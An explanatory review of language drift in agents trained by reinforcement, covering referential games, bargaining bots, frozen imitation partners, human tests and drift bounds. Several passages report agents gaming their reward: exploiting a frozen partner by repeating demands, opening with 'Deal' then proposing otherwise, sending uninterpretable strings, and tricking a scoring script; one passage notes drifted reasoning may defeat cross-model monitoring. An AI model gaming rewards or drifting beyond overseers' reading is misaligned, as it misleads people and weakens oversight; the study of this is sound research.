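# Fixed partners, partner populations and human interlocutors as constraints on language drift

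## Why does success between two trained agents not show that people understand them?

Language drift occurs when an artificial agent's messages move away from human language as the agent trains for reward on a task. The agent can produce English at the start because its developers have trained it on recordings of people. They then let it practise a task with a partner, usually another program, and reinforce whatever messages lead to success. The two programs can get steadily better at the task while their messages become harder for a person to follow. Much of the founding research dates from 2017 to 2021 and used small neural networks. Researchers have since found a related effect in the written reasoning of large language models.

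Many of the early experiments use a referential game. One agent, the speaker, sees a target, such as a picture, and sends a message about it. The listener sees the target among distractors and must pick it out using only the message. Both get the same reward, which depends on whether the pick was right. *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) uses a dialogue version, in which the agents take turns. A questioner bot reads a one-sentence caption of a hidden picture, an answerer bot sees the picture, and they exchange ten questions and answers in English. After each round, the questioner predicts a list of numbers describing the picture's visual features, and the reward is how much closer that round brought the prediction to the truth.

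Training has two stages. In the first, supervised pretraining, the network reads a recorded human dialogue up to some point and adjusts its parameters to make what the person actually said next more probable. This gives passable English. Das and colleagues objected that this stage never lets the network steer a conversation, because the training procedure discards whatever the network answers and continues with the human answer. The second stage, reward-driven fine-tuning, is meant to address this.

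The usual algorithm for that stage, REINFORCE, learns by trial and error. The agent's network assigns a probability to every possible message, and the agent samples one, plays the game and receives a reward R. The algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters by a small amount proportional to R, so that a positive reward makes the message more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. Averaged over many games, these steps follow the gradient of expected reward, $\nabla J = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla \log \pi(m \mid s)]$, where $\pi(m \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent sends message m after observing s. No term in this expression refers to English. In joint training, the speaker and the listener both learn from the shared task, so each adapts to a partner that is also changing.

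### Ten words, ten meanings

Suppose there are ten meanings and ten words, and the speaker's code gives each meaning its own word. The listener turns each word back into a meaning, and the pair earns a reward of 1 when it matches the speaker's original meaning. With any such code, the pair earns 1 every time if the listener inverts the code. The first meaning can take any of ten words, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, which gives 10! = 3,628,800 possible codes. All of them can earn the same perfect reward, but exactly one is the code people use.

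A person who listens to a code drawn at random from those codes will get, on average, one meaning in ten right, which is no better than guessing. If the speaker has only swapped two words, the partner score (success with the partner from training) stays at ten out of ten, but the human score (success with a person in that partner's place) drops to eight. Game theorists call this set-up the Lewis signaling game, and Das and colleagues describe their picture game as a generalization of it. They note that the obvious one-to-one code is not the only equilibrium in the classical game.

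Pretraining places both agents at or near the human code. In the toy example they would keep that code, since it already earns full reward and any one-sided change reduces it. Real agents, however, start well short of full reward. Where the listener misreads the human word, some other word may happen to work. REINFORCE then makes that word more probable, the listener adjusts to it, and from then on the reward does not penalize the new usage.

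In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019), a speaker translated French into English and a listener translated that English into German. The speaker's only reward was the probability that the listener gave to the correct German sentence, and English reference translations were used only for measurement. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 score for overlap with a reference translation, the German rose from 16.30 to 24.51 while the English fell from 27.18 to 12.38. In one run, the speaker wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development sentences whose English reference contains "child", though no training data linked the two words. For a sentence about a child sitting on a rock, the speaker wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the listener produced the German reference sentence word for word.

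The drift did not improve the German very much, either. When Lee and colleagues kept the French-to-English agent fixed and trained only the listener, the German score still reached 22.37, which is about three quarters of the gain from training both agents, with no change to the English.

Agents that start with no human language end up further from one. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, trained a questioner and an answerer from scratch on 64 objects that differed in colour, shape and style. Every variant reached near-perfect training reward. With 64 symbols available, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and enumerated the objects with arbitrary pairs of symbols; two quite different pairs both stood for a red filled triangle. On objects held out of training, the agents succeeded 25.6% of the time. Individual symbols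 acquired stable meanings only after Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer to four symbols and wiped its memory between rounds, and a person would still need a dictionary to read them.

### Kinds of drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. A target picture might show a girl with a red kite, and a distractor might show the same girl with a blue one.

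Structural drift damages fluency and grammar, as in "girl girl kite red red red". In semantic drift, the sentence stays fluent but no longer matches the picture. The speaker sends "the girl is holding a red ladder" because "ladder" has come to stand for kites. Pragmatic drift is harder to spot because the sentence itself has no fault. The speaker sends "the girl is holding a kite", which is good English and true. The trained listener picks the red kite every time because the pair has settled on that reading, but a person would have to guess. Lazaridou and colleagues use the gap between the speaker's scores with its partner and with humans as a proxy for pragmatic drift. They found such a gap even when the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written.

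A more recent definition puts everything into one quantity. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study language models that write out their reasoning and then earn reward only for a correct final answer. They define drift as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between human language and the model's output:

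$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{KL}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here x is a prompt, π is the model and P^HL is the distribution of human reasoning and answers. Sullivan and Koller grant that nobody can compute P^HL, so the definition is useful for proofs but not for measurement. They prove that drift has no upper limit when a model is rewarded only for its final answer, but does have one under supervised training on a fixed dataset. This is the ten-word argument on a larger scale, with one network both writing and reading the message. Because the definition covers reasoning and answer together, it also counts as drift a case where the wording of the reasoning stays the same but a different answer follows from it, which is close to pragmatic drift. The proof does not show how much drift to expect in practice.

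### What each measure misses

Two agents can score highly together whether or not people can understand their messages. In an informal example from *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020), two questioner bots in a picture-guessing game both tended to find the target, but one bot's questions were much easier to understand than the other's. Researchers therefore measure intelligibility separately, in five main ways.

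Perplexity measures how poorly a language model fitted to human text predicts a message, so it catches structural drift well. Lazaridou and colleagues report a closely related figure, the log-probability of a message, which was about −9 for a speaker pretrained on captions and −442 after unconstrained reward training had reduced its output to strings of "camping camping". But a predictable sentence can be about the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues give the exaggerated example of a fluent sentence about democracy sent to convey two elephants and a lion. They trained one speaker with a fluency term in its reward, and another with the same term plus a constraint tying messages to images. The first speaker's English scored slightly better under a language model but matched the English references less well (21.63 BLEU against 23.65).

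**Overlap with human descriptions**, measured by BLEU or by counting shared words, does test content. However, it requires reference texts and gives accurate paraphrases lower scores, and simple word counts ignore order. One speaker in the study by Lazaridou and colleagues produced "mike is jenny on the the tent" and still had a higher word overlap (0.78) than the plain captioning model (0.73). Overlap also ignores the distractor, so a true caption that fits both pictures can still score well. Lazaridou and colleagues tested how well such scores predicted whether a human listener would pick the correct picture, across nine speakers. Single-word overlap was a significant predictor for six speakers, fluency for three, and the log-probability of the message given the picture for none.

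In **ratings by onlookers**, people read a finished transcript. Das and colleagues showed people ten rounds of dialogue between the two bots plus sixteen pictures, and asked for their five best guesses at the picture under discussion. The true picture's mean rank improved from 3.70 with the supervised pair to 2.73 with the reward-tuned pair. They concluded that the language remained interpretable, as it evidently did in those transcripts. However, an onlooker reads questions that the trained questioner chose, and Das and colleagues observed that reward had shifted the questioner towards questions the answerer was good at. The transcripts therefore don't show whether the answerer can cope with a person's questions.

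**Cross-play** pairs an agent with partners from separate training runs and needs no human subjects. In the ten-word example, two independent runs would agree on one word in ten on average, so a poor cross-play score is good evidence of a private code. A good score is weaker evidence that people would understand the agent, because runs that share their data and architecture may depart from human usage in the same direction. However, Sullivan and Koller report evidence that separate reward-driven runs from one language model, on one dataset, each develop their own linguistic habits, and they suggest that such models may become unable to monitor one another's reasoning.

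The other measures are proxies for **task success with a person**. Measuring it directly costs money and gives noisy results. People also learn an agent's quirks as they play, so a good score late in a session may reflect the person's adaptation. The person and agent can also succeed for reasons unrelated to their messages, which matters for the best-known test of Das and colleagues' agents.

### GuessWhich

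In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) tested those agents with people in place of the questioner bot. In the game, GuessWhich, a person reads a machine-written caption of a hidden picture, asks the answerer bot nine questions, and names a best guess after each reply. At the end the person clicks on pictures until the right one turns up, and the number of clicks is the picture's rank. The researchers picked ten pools of pictures of medium difficulty, with distractors that resembled the target. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid bonuses for good guessing, and gave each worker ten games with a single answerer, partly to limit how far anyone could learn its habits. They collected data until 28 workers had finished with the supervised answerer and 28 with the reward-tuned one, for a total of 560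 games. They discarded the sessions of workers who did not complete all ten games, just under a quarter of those who started.

People needed 6.86 guesses on average with the supervised answerer (± 0.53, a 95% confidence interval) and 7.19 with the reward-tuned answerer (± 0.55). The mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank and gives most weight to the top places, was 0.27 with the supervised answerer and 0.25 with the reward-tuned one (each ± 0.03). Both measures slightly favour the supervised answerer, although the paper's text says the mean reciprocal rank favours the reward-tuned one. The difference in ranks was not significant (Mann-Whitney test, p = 0.44). The workers also rated their partner's accuracy, consistency, fluency, detail, and understanding of the image and the questions, and none of these ratings differed significantly between the two answerers.

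Reward training improved performance when bots played with other bots. Das and colleagues reported a gain of over three points in the target's percentile rank, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found a gain on their own pools. Chattopadhyay and colleagues then paired bots with people and measured the target's mean rank, where lower is better.

| Questioner | Supervised answerer | Reward-tuned answerer |
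|---|---|---|
| Person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Supervised bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reward-tuned bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Reward training improved the bot team's rank by 0.9 places, from 5.6 to 4.7, and almost all of that gain came from the questioner. Swapping in the reward-tuned answerer gained 0.3 places with one questioner and nothing with the other. GuessWhich therefore tested people with the answerer, the agent that had hardly improved. Nobody in the study answered questions from the reward-tuned questioner; Chattopadhyay and colleagues left that for future work.

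The human study also had limited statistical power. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 0.39 places on the difference between the two answerers, so the 95% interval for that difference runs from people doing 0.4 places better with the reward-tuned answerer to 1.1 places worse. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 1.1 places about four times in five, and one of 0.3 places about one time in eight. These rates are probably too high, because the calculation treats the games as independent, although each worker played ten and everyone saw the same ten pools. The data are evidence against a human gain as large as the bots' 0.9 places, but the study could easily have missed one as small as the answerer's own share of that gain.

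A better answerer may also have had little to add. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the supervised pair and tested it with random words. Replacing every word of every answer lowered its score by 0.8 percentile points after ten rounds, while replacing every word of the opening caption lowered it by 40.1. The pair was guessing from the caption, and the conversation contributed little. The paper did not test the reward-tuned pair. People in GuessWhich also had a caption, and with that and nine answers they beat random guessing by only about 25%.

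So GuessWhich is weak evidence that the reward-tuned answerer had drifted from English, though it is sometimes treated as stronger evidence. It does show that a better score for two bots was no guide to how either would do with a person. Later work from several of the same researchers supports this. In *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, Murahari, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2019) attribute the earlier gains to a pair that was "sufficiently in sync", without better answers from the answerer. They then discouraged the questioner from repeating itself. Onlookers, 200 for each version of the agents, rated the new dialogues as more consistent, fluent and detailed, but the answerer showed no statistically significant improvement over its predecessor on questions that people had asked.

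### Changing the partner

If the problem comes from two agents adapting to each other, researchers can change what the agent adapts to. A frozen partner, usually a model trained by supervised learning to imitate what people said or did, cannot adapt to a private code. In a population, each agent trains with many partners in turn, so a convention private to one pair is no longer rewarded. Pairing agents at random within a group is called community regularization. In human play, the agent's partners are live people, and it gets no reward for a message that a person misreads.

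Researchers use the word "interleaving" for two different practices. One inserts supervised training steps on recorded human data between reward-driven steps, with no person taking part, and the other alternates training against programs with live play against people. Some speakers in the study by Lazaridou and colleagues were trained with both captioning updates and reward updates. Their training did not include live human play, because the captions were recorded, a program supplied the rewards, and people played as listeners only in the test. Recorded captions can keep a speaker's wording close to what people once wrote, but they provide no feedback about whether a person who has just read the message picked the wrong picture.

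## How is an agent trained against a frozen imitation of a human?

When the partner is frozen, only the other agent learns. The partner stands in for a person because thousands of practice conversations with people would be slow and expensive.

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, used this method to train agents that bargain in English. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Record people doing the task in conversation with one another.
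2. Train a network on the recordings to predict each next word and the final decision. This gives an imitation model.
3. Make two copies, A and B, and freeze B.
4. Let A and B hold a conversation, and give A a score for its outcome.
5. Adjust A's parameters so that the words A produced become more probable if the score was above A's running average, and less probable if it was below. Leave B alone.
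6. After every four such updates, give A one supervised update on the human recordings. Then go back to step 4.

In step 5, the word at position t in a dialogue of length T gets the credit

$$R(x_t)=\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r^A-\mu)$$

where r^A is A's score, μ is the running average of earlier scores, and γ = 0.95 is a discount that gives more credit to words near the end. REINFORCE then uses this credit as its reward. Subtracting μ matters because scores in this task never fall below zero. Without it, A would reinforce whatever it had said on the way to a poor deal.

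### The ten-word code with a frozen listener

If the listener in the ten-word game is instead frozen and knows the human code perfectly, it cannot learn to decode any other code, so only the human one earns full reward. The partner score now rises and falls with the human score. If the speaker swaps two words, its reward drops from ten out of ten to eight, and further training favours swapping them back.

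This training works only as well as the listener imitates people. If the listener swaps the meanings of two words, the speaker will learn to swap them too, and will score ten with the listener but eight with a person. In this game, people will understand a perfectly trained speaker on exactly as many words as the listener interprets correctly.

Real listeners can also receive far more than ten possible messages. A neural network responds to any string of words, including strings no person would write, and a few of those may produce the response the speaker is rewarded for. Freezing the listener fixes its response to each string but doesn't make that response human. *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue* (Yarats and Lewis, 2017), a follow-up by two members of the same team, reports that a learner can earn high rewards this way, using uninterpretable strings that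 its partner was never trained on.

### The bargaining game

Two players see the same five to seven objects, a mix of books, hats and balls, and chat about how to divide them. Each player has private values for the objects that total 10 points across the whole set. Some objects have value for both players, so they cannot both score 10. When one player declares a deal, both separately enter the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns, they may also give up, and both score zero. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) adapts the game for large language models.

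Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk produced 5,808 dialogues from 2,236 scenarios, for 15 cents a dialogue plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximum score. They reached a deal in 80.1% of the dialogues and averaged 6.0 points each. Lewis and colleagues kept 252 scenarios for testing and trained the imitation model on dialogues from the rest, using each dialogue once from each player's side. Reward training then used 4,086 simulated conversations.

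They froze B because updating both agents, they write, "led to divergence from human language". The paper reports no score, perplexity or human test for a pair that learned jointly. Lewis's slides for a talk on the project, *Deal of No Deal?*, show a sample of the drifted language. One agent says "i can i i everything else" and the other replies "balls have zero to me to me", repeating the last two words many times.

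In July 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down its bots in alarm because they had invented a language. Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic and no shutdown. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, he said, so it stopped those experiments and changed the training. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, interviewed another of the researchers, Dhruv Batra, and gives the same account.

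### Scores with the model and with people

Lewis and colleagues tested their agents on the held-out scenarios, both with the frozen imitation model and with people on Mechanical Turk. They told these people to expect a human partner. They also tested rollouts, which plan each message without changing the parameters. The agent drafts ten candidate messages, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the candidate with the best average result. One network generates both sides of these simulations, because it has learned to predict both speakers' words. In each pair of scores below, the agent's own score comes first.

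| Agent | With frozen model: all dialogues | With frozen model: deals | With people: all dialogues | With people: agreed deals only | With people: deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
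| Reward-trained, with rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

With the frozen model, reward training raised the agent's score from 5.4 to 7.1. With people, the agent's score fell from 4.7 to 4.3, and the people's average score also fell, from 5.8 to 5.0. The reward-trained agent earned about 3% more per deal than the supervised agent but made 12% fewer deals.

The paper claims to be the first to show that end-to-end dialogue agents trained with reinforcement learning outperform their supervised counterparts in negotiations with people. For points scored, this is true only if the average excludes failed negotiations. If failures count as zero, which is what they were worth to the players, the supervised agent averages 4.7 points, compared with 4.3 for the reward-trained agent without rollouts and 4.6 with them. Counting only agreed deals favors agents that refuse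 to compromise. An agent that accepted only 10-point deals would average 10 on its agreed deals but might score almost nothing overall.

The case for rollouts doesn't depend on this choice. Over all dialogues with people, the supervised agent scored half a point more with rollouts than without. Adding reward training to rollouts raised the score on agreed deals from 7.1 to 8.0 but lowered the score over all dialogues from 5.2 to 4.6.

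Lewis and colleagues also report that the reward-trained agent with rollouts outscored its human partners, both across all conversations and across only those that ended in a deal. Its lead across all conversations was 0.4 points, and its partners' score was the lowest human score in the table. The agent's conversations with people ended without a deal 43% of the time, although Facebook's announcement presented it as a match for human negotiators and described the model as negotiating until it reaches a successful outcome.

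Lewis and colleagues found that the goal-driven agents wasted fewer points in their deals with people. The share of deals that nobody could have improved for one player without hurting the other was 66.2% for the supervised agent, 69.1% after reward training, and 82.4% when rollouts were added.

All these comparisons with people need some caution. The paper reports that the increase in failed negotiations is significant, but it gives no error margins for the scores and doesn't state the number of conversations with people, so the drop from 4.7 to 4.3 could be noise.

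Yarats and Lewis later got a more favourable result. They ran 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, pairing people at random with one of several agents or with another person. A word-by-word agent similar to the 2017 one scored 5.30 with supervised training only and 6.01 after reward training, while people scored 6.64. Yarats and Lewis do not report how many of these negotiations ended in a deal, so it's hard to say whether the agent had become less likely to drive people away. The two studies leave the effect of reward training on the score with people unsettled.

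### How far did the language move?

Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity in the opposite direction from the fluency tests described earlier, scoring how poorly the agent itself predicts what people wrote in the test dialogues. Perplexity was 5.47 for the supervised agent and 7% higher, at 5.86, for the reward-trained one. The reward-trained agent was marginally more human-like on another measure, in which each agent ranked 2,083 human messages by how well they fitted a given point in a conversation. The message a person had actually sent ranked 517.6th on average with the reward-trained agent and 521.8th with the supervised one.

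Neither figure suggests much drift. Lewis and colleagues point out that higher perplexity may reflect different decisions about what to say rather than worse English. An agent that has stopped accepting the first offer will also predict acceptances badly. Few people in the test seemed to realize they were talking to a machine. In the later study, people rated their partner's language from 1 to 5, and the word-by-word agent averaged 3.56 without reward training and 3.52 with it. Human partners averaged 3.85.

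People could evidently read the messages, so what went wrong with them was mostly a matter of bargaining.

### Why repeating a demand worked on the model

The reward-trained agents tended to repeat the same demand, sometimes in slightly different words. In one exchange on Lewis's slides, the agent sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times. Its partner asks whether it is reading the messages, then ends the talks with "No deal".

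The frozen model was susceptible to this because imitation training had made it compromise too readily. Lewis and colleagues explain that it often gives acceptance a higher probability than a counter-offer, because there are fewer ways to word an acceptance. Each time a demand is repeated, the model may therefore accept it. If it accepted a particular demand with probability 0.3 each time, at least one of five attempts would succeed 83% of the time ($1-0.7^5$). Because its parameters never changed, the model was as susceptible to repetition in the last practice conversation as in the first.

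People often chose zero points over giving in to a partner that would not compromise. This is a poor choice under the rules of the game, and the imitation model did not capture it well. The agent had therefore learned from thousands of conversations in which badgering worked better than it would with people.

Agents behave similarly when they don't choose their own words. In *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), agents trained with a fixed partner exchanged coded moves called dialogue acts instead of free text. They too kept making the same unfair proposals to their partner. Supervised updates on human dialogues don't reliably prevent this repetition. Yarats and Lewis found a message repeated word for word in 12% of the dialogues of an agent trained with both kinds of update.

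The reward-trained agent with rollouts had another habit, which is closer to pragmatic drift. It would open a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then propose something different, which frustrated people. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human recordings such phrases usually come at the end of a negotiation, when the other player rarely argues further. The agent's simulated partner would therefore tend to accept the new proposal, while a real partner notices the contradiction. Yarats and Lewis saw this behaviour only in agents that used rollouts, so planning against an imitation can produce it without any change to the partner's code.

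### Freezing and supervised updates compared

The 2017 agent had two safeguards, a frozen partner and regular supervised updates. Lewis and colleagues measured only the combination, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Later experiments help separate the two effects, though they used different games and networks.

Freezing the partner does not by itself prevent language drift. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, trained an agent on recorded conversations about bookings and travel. The agent wrote a reply at each of the system's turns, but the rest of the recording stayed the same whatever it wrote, and a script rewarded it for supplying the requested information. Without supervised updates, its success rate rose from 61% to 79%, while the overlap of its replies with the human ones fell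 from 18.9 BLEU to 1.4. One of its replies was little more than a string of train numbers and days. The agent had exploited a weakness in the script, which required no private agreement with a partner. A single supervised update after every hundred reward updates improved the wording but limited the success rate.

Zhao and colleagues also combined both safeguards in the bargaining game, using one supervised update for every four reward updates and a user simulator trained only to imitate people. The agent's reward rose from 3.75 to 7.61, but its perplexity rose from 5.23 to 8.23, a 57% increase compared with 7% in the original study. Across 200 test scenarios it used only five different messages, down from 109 before reward training. It had learned to insist on the hat and the ball until the simulator accepted. Lewis's slides describe reward training as sensitive to its settings, which may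 partly explain the difference between the studies.

Zhao and colleagues had more success when they froze part of the learner. In this agent, one component chose what to say and another put it into words, and reward training changed only the first. With no supervised updates, the agent reached a reward of 7.27 with a perplexity of 6.14, and the number of different messages grew from 58 to 202. They did not test any of these agents with people. Yarats and Lewis had built a similar agent for the same game, and it repeated a message in only 1% of its dialogues.

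*On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct test of freezing. In its referential game with ten photographs, the speaker and listener both start with supervised training on human captions. The speaker is then frozen while the listener keeps learning, so the listener can't change the speaker's language and has to learn to interpret its descriptions as they are. Lee and colleagues similarly trained only the German translator.

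Leaving aside the populations that Lowe and colleagues also trained, they compared these schedules after the initial supervised training:

| Schedule | Speaker | Supervised updates continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised first, then reward only | Learns | No |
| Alternating | Learns | Yes |
| Alternating, speaker frozen | Never changes again | Yes, for the listener |
| Alternating, speaker frozen at random | Frozen at some steps, learns at others | Yes |

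Another schedule chose randomly at each step between a supervised and a reward update. Lowe and colleagues compared the schedules by how well the listener identified photographs from human captions it had not seen in training. Stopping the supervised updates gave much worse results than any other schedule. Freezing improved results slightly and sped up learning, which they tentatively attribute to reduced drift. They describe the differences between schedules as relatively small overall and doubt that the ranking would necessarily hold in another task.

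In the alternating schedule, the listener's performance on human captions usually fell after a block of reward updates and recovered after the next supervised block. Over the whole run, it improved. The supervised updates were repairing damage during training, which would explain why freezing the speaker added so little. However, this is evidence only about the listener's comprehension of recorded human captions, because nobody tested whether people could understand the speaker.

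Lowe and colleagues also noticed that a pair with a permanently frozen speaker did poorly when the agents played with each other, so they introduced random freezing. They don't explain the poor performance, but a speaker that never learns from the game can't find out which details help a listener tell two photographs apart.

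## Do messages tuned to a frozen listener still work for people?

If the listener stays frozen, the speaker can keep learning which details tell two pictures apart. Lazaridou and colleagues trained some speakers with frozen listeners and others with listeners that learned alongside them, then replaced the listeners with people.

Their game uses Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 synthetic cartoon pictures with about six human captions each. The listener chooses between the target and a single distractor, and the reward is 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. The main test has 1,000 pairs of similar pictures. A human listener given a random human caption of the target chose correctly 81% of the time. Accuracy rose to 97% when a human speaker looked at both pictures and picked the most useful caption. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds, but even a speaker with perfect English can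 evidently learn from the reward which captions are more useful.

Both program listeners are the same kind of network, which converts the message and each picture into lists of numbers and chooses the picture that best matches the message. The joint listener learns during the game, while the frozen one learned beforehand from human captions that a simple rule had picked because they shared few words with the distractor's captions. On captions picked by that rule, the frozen listener found the target 82% of the time and people 87%.

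### Training with a joint listener

Lazaridou and colleagues compared several types of speaker:

- An emergent speaker learns from reward alone. Its messages have ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100, and the symbols start with no meaning.
- A plain captioner learns only from human captions. It never sees the distractor and gets no reward.
- Reward fine-tuning starts from the captioner and changes its parameters with REINFORCE. One version adds a KL penalty, which charges the speaker for diverging from the original captioner.
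- A multi-task speaker learns from human captions and from reward at the same time.
- A reranker leaves the captioner unchanged, draws 20 captions of the target from it, and learns which one to send.

The rerankers come in two designs. The product-of-experts reranker scores each caption by how well it suits the target and distractor. The noisy-channel reranker estimates how likely a listener is to pick the target after reading the caption, and multiplies this by the probability the captioner assigns to the caption.

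Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 human judgements for each speaker. The emergent speaker scored 0.98 with its joint listener but 0.50 with people, no better than guessing. Speakers that began with English did better with people. The plain captioner scored 0.78 with people when it always chose the most likely next word. Fine-tuning its parameters for reward lowered this to 0.62, or to 0.69 with the KL penalty. The multi-task speaker scored 0.94 with its partner and 0.71 with people. The rerankers scored higher with people than the plain captioner, at 0.81 for product of experts and 0.86 for noisy channel, but only the noisy-channel score was significantly higher.

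To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a product-of-experts reranker choose only among captions that people had written for the target, so every message was fluent and true. When only the reranker learned from reward, people scored 0.92 and the joint listener scored 0.88. When the speaker's vision network also learned, people scored 0.90 and the joint listener 0.92. When both agents' vision networks learned, the human score fell to 0.88 and the joint listener's rose to 0.96.

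In one of these games the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, and the listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had settled on a narrower meaning, such as a yellow hat, or even on something like the brightness of the pixels.

### Training with a frozen listener

They then retrained four of the speakers with rewards from the frozen listener. The intervals in this table are based on the assumption that the new human tests also had 400 judgements per speaker.

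| Speaker | Human score after joint training | Human score after frozen-listener training | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.69 | 0.75 | +0.06 (0.00 to +0.12) |
| Multi-task | 0.71 | 0.68 | −0.03 (−0.09 to +0.03) |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.81 | 0.86 | +0.05 (0.00 to +0.10) |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 (−0.04 to +0.06) |

With 400 judgements, a score near 0.75 has a margin of error of about ±0.04, and the difference between two such scores has one of about ±0.06. None of the four changes exceeds this margin, though the two largest come close. The four changes average a gain of 0.02, with an interval from −0.01 to +0.05. The paper concludes that the frozen listener's reward improves the weaker models, but one of these, the multi-task speaker, got slightly worse. Freezing the listener may well have helped people a little,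 but the study is too small to settle it.

The type of speaker mattered much more. After frozen-listener training, the rerankers beat the other two speakers by at least 0.11, about twice the margin of error. They also beat the plain captioner by 0.08 or 0.09. The multi-task speaker scored 0.10 below a captioner that had never received a reward. The margins of error assume that the judgements are independent. But annotators each judged many messages, and they judged different groups of speakers in separate sessions, so the true margins of error are probably somewhat wider.

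Part of the rerankers' advantage may come from having both pictures as input when they choose a caption. The reward-fine-tuned speaker receives only the target and learns about distractors indirectly, through its average reward.

All four retrained speakers scored higher with the frozen listener than with people. Lazaridou and colleagues also used the frozen listener to test the speakers trained with a joint listener, and the last column gives the gap in that test.

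| Speaker | Frozen listener's score | Human score | Gap | Gap if trained with a joint listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward fine-tuning, KL penalty | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Multi-task | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Product-of-experts reranker | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The frozen listener was a good guide to people's choices when speakers had been trained without it, and the paper reports that its choices significantly predicted theirs. It was a worse guide once speakers had been trained on its choices. Training the multi-task speaker with it raised the listener's score from 0.71 to 0.80, while the human score fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The gap of 0.01 for the noisy-channel reranker is well within sampling error, but the other three gaps are larger than chance would readily explain.

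### How far can a speaker exploit a frozen listener?

A frozen listener may misread some messages from the start. Suppose it is slightly more likely to choose the yellow hat when it reads "Mike has a hat". A speaker can then earn reward by sending that sentence whenever the target has the yellow hat, but people will still have to guess. The bargaining agent of Lewis and colleagues similarly learned to repeat demands that its frozen partner tended to accept.

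The damage depends on how much the listener and people differ, and on how strongly training favours the messages on which they differ. For a given pair of pictures, let L(m) be the probability that the frozen listener picks the target after reading message m, and H(m) the probability that a person does. Let p(m) be the probability that the base model produces m, and q(m) the probability that the trained speaker sends it. Then define

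$$e=\sum_m p(m)\,|L(m)-H(m)|,\qquad C=\max_m \frac{q(m)}{p(m)}$$

Here e is the average difference between listener and person over the base model's messages, and C is the largest factor by which training raises any message's probability. The gap after training is

$$\sum_m q(m)\,[L(m)-H(m)]\;\le\;\sum_m q(m)\,|L(m)-H(m)|\;\le\;C\sum_m p(m)\,|L(m)-H(m)|\;=\;C\,e$$

The first step leaves out cases where the person does better than the listener. The second uses the fact that q(m) is at most C times p(m).

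A reranker that picks one of 20 samples can send a message m only if m is among them. Each sample is m with probability p(m), so the reranker sends m with probability at most 20p(m), however it chooses. C is therefore at most 20, and if e = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.40.

That is a very loose limit. The most harmful way to reach e = 0.02 is for the listener to be certainly right and people certainly wrong on 2% of messages, with perfect agreement on the rest. A batch of 20 would then contain at least one such message 33% of the time ($1-0.98^{20}$), so a reranker that always picked it would have a gap of 0.33. If the harmful messages instead left people guessing between two pictures, people would still be right half the time. Such messages could then make up 4% of the base model's output, and the worst gap would be 0.28. Real rerankers are also unlikely to consistently pick these messages,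 because an ordinary caption that clearly separates the pictures scores just as well. Lazaridou and colleagues found gaps of 0.07 and 0.01.

The average scores don't determine e either. When the plain captioner sent the most likely of 20 sampled captions, the frozen listener and people both scored 0.77. But they may have failed on quite different captions, in which case e could be large.

The limit of 20 applies to both rerankers, so it doesn't explain why their gaps differ. The gaps may differ because the noisy-channel reranker counts the captioner's own probability in favour of a caption, while the product-of-experts version retrained with the frozen listener gave it no weight.

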